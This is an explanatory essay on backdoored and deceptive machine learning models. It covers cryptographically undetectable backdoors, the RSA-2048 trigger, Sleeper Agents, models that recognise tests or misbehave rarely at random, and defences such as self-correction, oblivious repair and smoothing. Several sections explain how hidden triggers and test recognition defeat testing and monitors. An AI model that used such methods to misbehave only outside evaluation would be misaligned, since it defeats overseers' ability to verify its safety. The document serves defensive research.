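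"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography relies on them.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original would amount to forging a digital signature, the code that proves who wrote a message. Testing therefore fails, because any efficient test with a realistic chance of finding such an input would also break the signature scheme. This applies to plain sampling, importance sampling, splitting and gradient searches.

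Suppose one input in 2^256 activates the backdoor. A machine testing a billion random inputs per second since the Big Bang would have had about a 4 × 10^-51 chance of finding such an input. The 64-bit model has too few possible inputs to hide a backdoor this way, because a million such machines could test them all in about five hours.

A tester who concludes that p is below 10^-6 for the backdoored model is correct. But inputs in use need not come from the reference distribution, because whoever holds the key can supply a trigger at any time. Seeing some of these triggers doesn't help someone without the key produce new ones.

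### When the tester can read the weights

Someone who reads the weights might notice the mechanism this backdoor adds, but still couldn't find an input that activates it. Further training may not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can rewrite any network as one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent does not change, whatever the training objective.

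For two simple kinds of network, they also constructed backdoors that a tester cannot detect, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers from training. Both kinds have one hidden layer that keeps its random initial weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the honest algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers. One result assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, as does much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. The other assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern in random data. A weakness of these backdoors is that anyone who sees a single triggered input can produce more.

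Most networks in practical use are trained in every layer, and it remained an open question whether such a backdoor could survive that. Even so, the white-box result limits what efficient verifiers can do. Suppose the honest procedure always produces a robust network. The backdoored version has a failure close to every input, so a verifier that never certifies falsely cannot certify it at any input. An efficient verifier cannot distinguish the two networks, so it must almost always fail to certify the honest one too. Complete verifiers avoid this limit by taking exponential time in the worst case, and randomized smoothing avoids it by certifying a different classifier. Mechanistic estimates that use only the weights do not avoid it.

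A client could instead demand a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The client would also need to know which procedure to ask for, and many clients hire a company because they lack that knowledge.

### The factors of RSA-2048

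A hidden trigger can exist without a key or a dishonest trainer. A security company published the 617-digit number RSA-2048 as a challenge to find its two prime factors, and nobody is known to have found them. A model could behave well until an input contains those two primes, and then behave catastrophically. The primes don't have to be stored in the model, because it can check a proposed pair with one multiplication.

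A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* attributes this example to Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The example is deliberately contrived, to show how adversarial training could fail. The adversary can't produce this input, so training never penalises the behaviour.

A tester might suspect this trigger and write prompts that present two 1,024-bit numbers as the factors of RSA-2048. If the tester picks a random prime of that length and finds the other number by division, the pair is correct with a probability of about 1.6 × 10^-305. A tester who could do much better would have a method for factoring RSA-2048. One can define a distribution in which every prompt contains the true factors, but nobody can currently sample from it.

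The model may still receive the trigger in use. If faster computers or better algorithms reveal the factors, someone will probably publish them, and any model with access to the news could see them. The density ratio of such an input would be so large that the bound on failures in use would be uninformative. Many copies of the model might also receive the trigger on the same day, so a low failure rate in earlier years would not rule out many failures at once.

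### Widening the test distribution

This problem remains even if testers widen the test distribution, as the Alignment Research Center proposes, for example by adding noise to the training data or having other AI systems rewrite it. Even in the test aimed at RSA-2048, the trigger adds only about 10^-305 to the estimated failure probability. If the model also has an ordinary failure probability of 10^-9, a 1% error in estimating that probability is almost 300 orders of magnitude larger than the trigger's contribution.

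ARC acknowledges that its proposal would miss an input that an AI system expects but the testers cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. ARC does not yet have a method for including the system's knowledge of future inputs in the estimate.

A tester could also ask what the model would do if its check of the factors succeeded. The failure probability is the tiny probability that the check succeeds times the probability of misbehaviour if it does, which is close to 1. A tester who could read this second probability from the weights wouldn't need the factors. Relaxed adversarial training is one such proposal, where the adversary doesn't have to produce a concrete failing input.

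ARC describes a dilemma for estimates that work this way. If the estimate includes combinations of activations that no input can produce, it will also count failures that would occur only if an internal check failed, even when that check never fails, and harmless models will be rated unsafe. If it includes only combinations that real inputs produce, it will stay at zero until a failing input is found.

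Suppose the 64-bit model is equally likely to have one failing input or none, and nobody can tell which. A sensible estimate of p is half of 2^-64, or about 2.7 × 10^-20, but an estimate restricted to real inputs would be zero. ARC tentatively proposes tracking summary figures such as means and variances, without requiring that any actual distribution match all of them.

### Models that recognise a test

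The trigger can also be any sign that the model is not in a test. ARC's case for estimating tiny probabilities relied on a deceptive model occasionally mistaking a test for real use. A model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 cannot make that mistake, because no tester can fake them.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, showed that conditional misbehaviour can survive safety training. The researchers trained language models to write secure or exploitable code depending on the year given in the prompt. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. Anyone who knew these triggers could easily produce them, so the result doesn't depend on cryptography.

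A model can develop the ability to recognise tests without anyone planting it. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that the reasoning of some language models includes statements that a situation is probably a test. In some experiments, suppressing this recognition made misconduct more common. These findings show that test inputs can differ from real ones in ways a model can detect, though not that the models were waiting for a chance to cause harm. When a model can detect the difference, a test without failures provides little evidence about its behaviour in real use.

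Testing on recorded real inputs removes many of these differences. However, recordings cannot contain news of later events, and testing a model that takes actions also requires a convincing simulation of their consequences.

A model could evade testing without being able to distinguish tests from real use. ARC notes that deployment normally lasts much longer than training, so a model could misbehave at random, rarely enough to go unnoticed until deployment. A model that misbehaves on average once in 100 million uses has a 97% chance of passing a test of 3 million draws. The relaxed claim at a tolerance of 10^-6 is true of this model, and only a much smaller tolerance would rule it out.

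### From most inputs to every input

A guarantee for most inputs can become a guarantee for every input if the answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld published a method for this, called self-correction, in 1990.

Suppose the 64-bit model f should report whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Call the correct function ℓ. Let x + r be the input x with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1, and add answers by the rule 1 + 1 = 0. The function is then linear, meaning that ℓ(x + r) = ℓ(x) + ℓ(r). Suppose f agrees with ℓ on all but a share ε of inputs. For any input x, including a trigger, the method works as follows:

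1. Draw r uniformly at random and run the model on r. The answer f(r) is wrong with probability at most ε.
2. Run the model on x + r. This input is also uniformly random, whatever x is, so f(x + r) is wrong with probability at most ε.
3. Return f(x + r) − f(r). With probability at least 1 − 2ε both answers are right, and the result is then ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(r) = ℓ(x).

With ε = 10^-6, each result is wrong with probability at most 2 × 10^-6, and the majority of eleven results is wrong with probability at most 3 × 10^-32. Summed over all 2^64 inputs, this bounds the probability of an error on at least one input at about 5 × 10^-13. If the bound on ε holds, a developer can therefore draw eleven values of r once the model is fixed, keep them, and be almost certain of the universal claim that the corrected model is right on every input. Each answer takes 22 runs.

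The developer can check the assumption without knowing ℓ by testing whether f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for random x and y. If this fails with probability at most ε, some linear function agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. A few dozen known answers then show whether this is the right function, because two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs.

Self-correction defeats a hidden trigger because the attacker cannot choose r, so each run has a density ratio of 1 whatever x the attacker chooses.

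### Removing triggers without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply this idea to backdoors. They compare their defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. They assume that the correct labels have a certain structure, but they assume only that the suspect model is accurate on average, which a small test can confirm. The repaired model is then essentially the same whatever backdoor the original contained. It may still make mistakes, but an attacker can't choose which inputs cause them.

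One of their methods applies when the correct labels are a weighted sum of parities, which are odd-or-even functions like ℓ, with each weight either zero or substantial. The method queries the suspect model to identify the important parities, then estimates their weights from new labelled data. A backdoor that changes a millionth of a classifier's answers can shift the weight of any parity by at most two millionths, so it can neither hide an important parity nor add a false one. With 64-bit inputs, the method works for labels given by a decision tree with at most six yes-or-no questions about single bits. The nonzero weights are then at least 1/32, and the theorem tolerates an error rate of about 7 × 10^-6.

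Real-valued inputs are harder to handle. If inputs come from a bounded region, x + r may fall outside it, and its distribution depends on x, so an attacker can influence both. For linear functions, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) draw two random points on a line with x, chosen so that each taken alone is uniformly distributed over the region. They extrapolate from the model's answers at these points to a value at x, repeat this several times, and take the median.

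This method loses precision. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together and far from x. Extending the line over that distance magnifies small errors. With 100 input variables, guaranteeing an answer to within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. For polynomials of degree d in n variables, the errors grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is about 700 million for a cubic in 100 variables.

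Repair depends on some structure in the correct labels. If they form a random pattern, the answers on some inputs give no information about the answers on others, and repairing the model is no easier than learning from scratch. Nobody knows how to split an arbitrary chatbot request into random requests whose answers determine the right reply.

### Triggers in random places

In Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the attacker may choose the function but not the trigger. The defender sees a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger:

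1. The attacker chooses a reference distribution D and a function f.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that gives a different answer on x* but differs from f with probability at most ε under D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

If the attacker could also choose the trigger, the defender could do no better than guess. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that the attacker would find two functions that agree on most inputs and choose as the trigger an input on which they disagree. The defender then couldn't tell which function was the original.

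With a random trigger and unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed with high probability exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, which measures a function class's flexibility. The defender learns a new function from the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then compares the new function's answer on the suspicious input with the model's. The sample must be small enough that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

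For ε = 10^-6, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. If the VC dimension d is 100, the defender is wrong in at most about 0.15% of cases. But a neural network's VC dimension can exceed its number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters may need an ε far below 10^-9.

Christiano and colleagues proved a stricter limit for efficient defenders. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can detect a hidden trigger noticeably better than by guessing for general programs of moderate size, even when the altered program differs from the original on a single input. The attacker can scramble the program so that the defender can't tell which input it treats as an exception. A defender who had a secret from the program's construction could find the trigger easily, which is one reason to study defences that also use records of training.

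Decision trees allow a fast defence that looks at how the model reaches its answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random bits, and ε is 10^-12. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 0.1%. If the altered tree changes the answer on only a fraction ε of inputs, the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the original and altered trees must add up to at least 40. At least one of those leaves is therefore at depth 20 or more, and since the trigger is random, it is almost always the one in the altered tree. The defender only has to run the tree once and reject the input if its leaf is that deep.

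Such a defence is harder for other models. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that give different outputs on only one input, yet every gate in the altered formula receives each possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. A monitor that checks individual gates for unusual signals would therefore detect none.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for models that behave well only in training, and point out where the analogy fails. The trigger of such a model arises from its design and training data rather than at random, and may be an input like the factors of RSA-2048. A defence that learns a new function may also reproduce the problem, since learning created it. They see more promise in defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, but have few examples.

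### Smoothing against a planted trigger

Randomized smoothing also draws its randomness after the attacker has chosen an input, and it needs no linear or polynomial structure. Its protection against small changes to the input holds for any base model, including a suspect one. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that the averaged model is also nearly as accurate as the original if the correct labels change smoothly across inputs.

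Adding noise to the input neutralises a backdoor only if the trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that makes larger changes, or design the backdoor to work even after noise has altered the trigger. Adding more noise eventually makes the model useless on ordinary inputs.

An attacker who controls training can also corrupt everything around one chosen input, as Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) point out. Suppose a smoothed version of the 64-bit model flips each bit with probability 0.05, and the attacker makes the base model wrong on every input within six flips of x. This affects about 83 million inputs, only 4.5 × 10^-12 of the total, so the relaxed claim at 10^-6 can still hold. But 96% of the noisy copies of x fall in that region, so the smoothed model gives the wrong answer at x and certifies it. Self-correction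 uses uniformly random inputs, each of which has only a 4.5 × 10^-12 chance of falling in the region.
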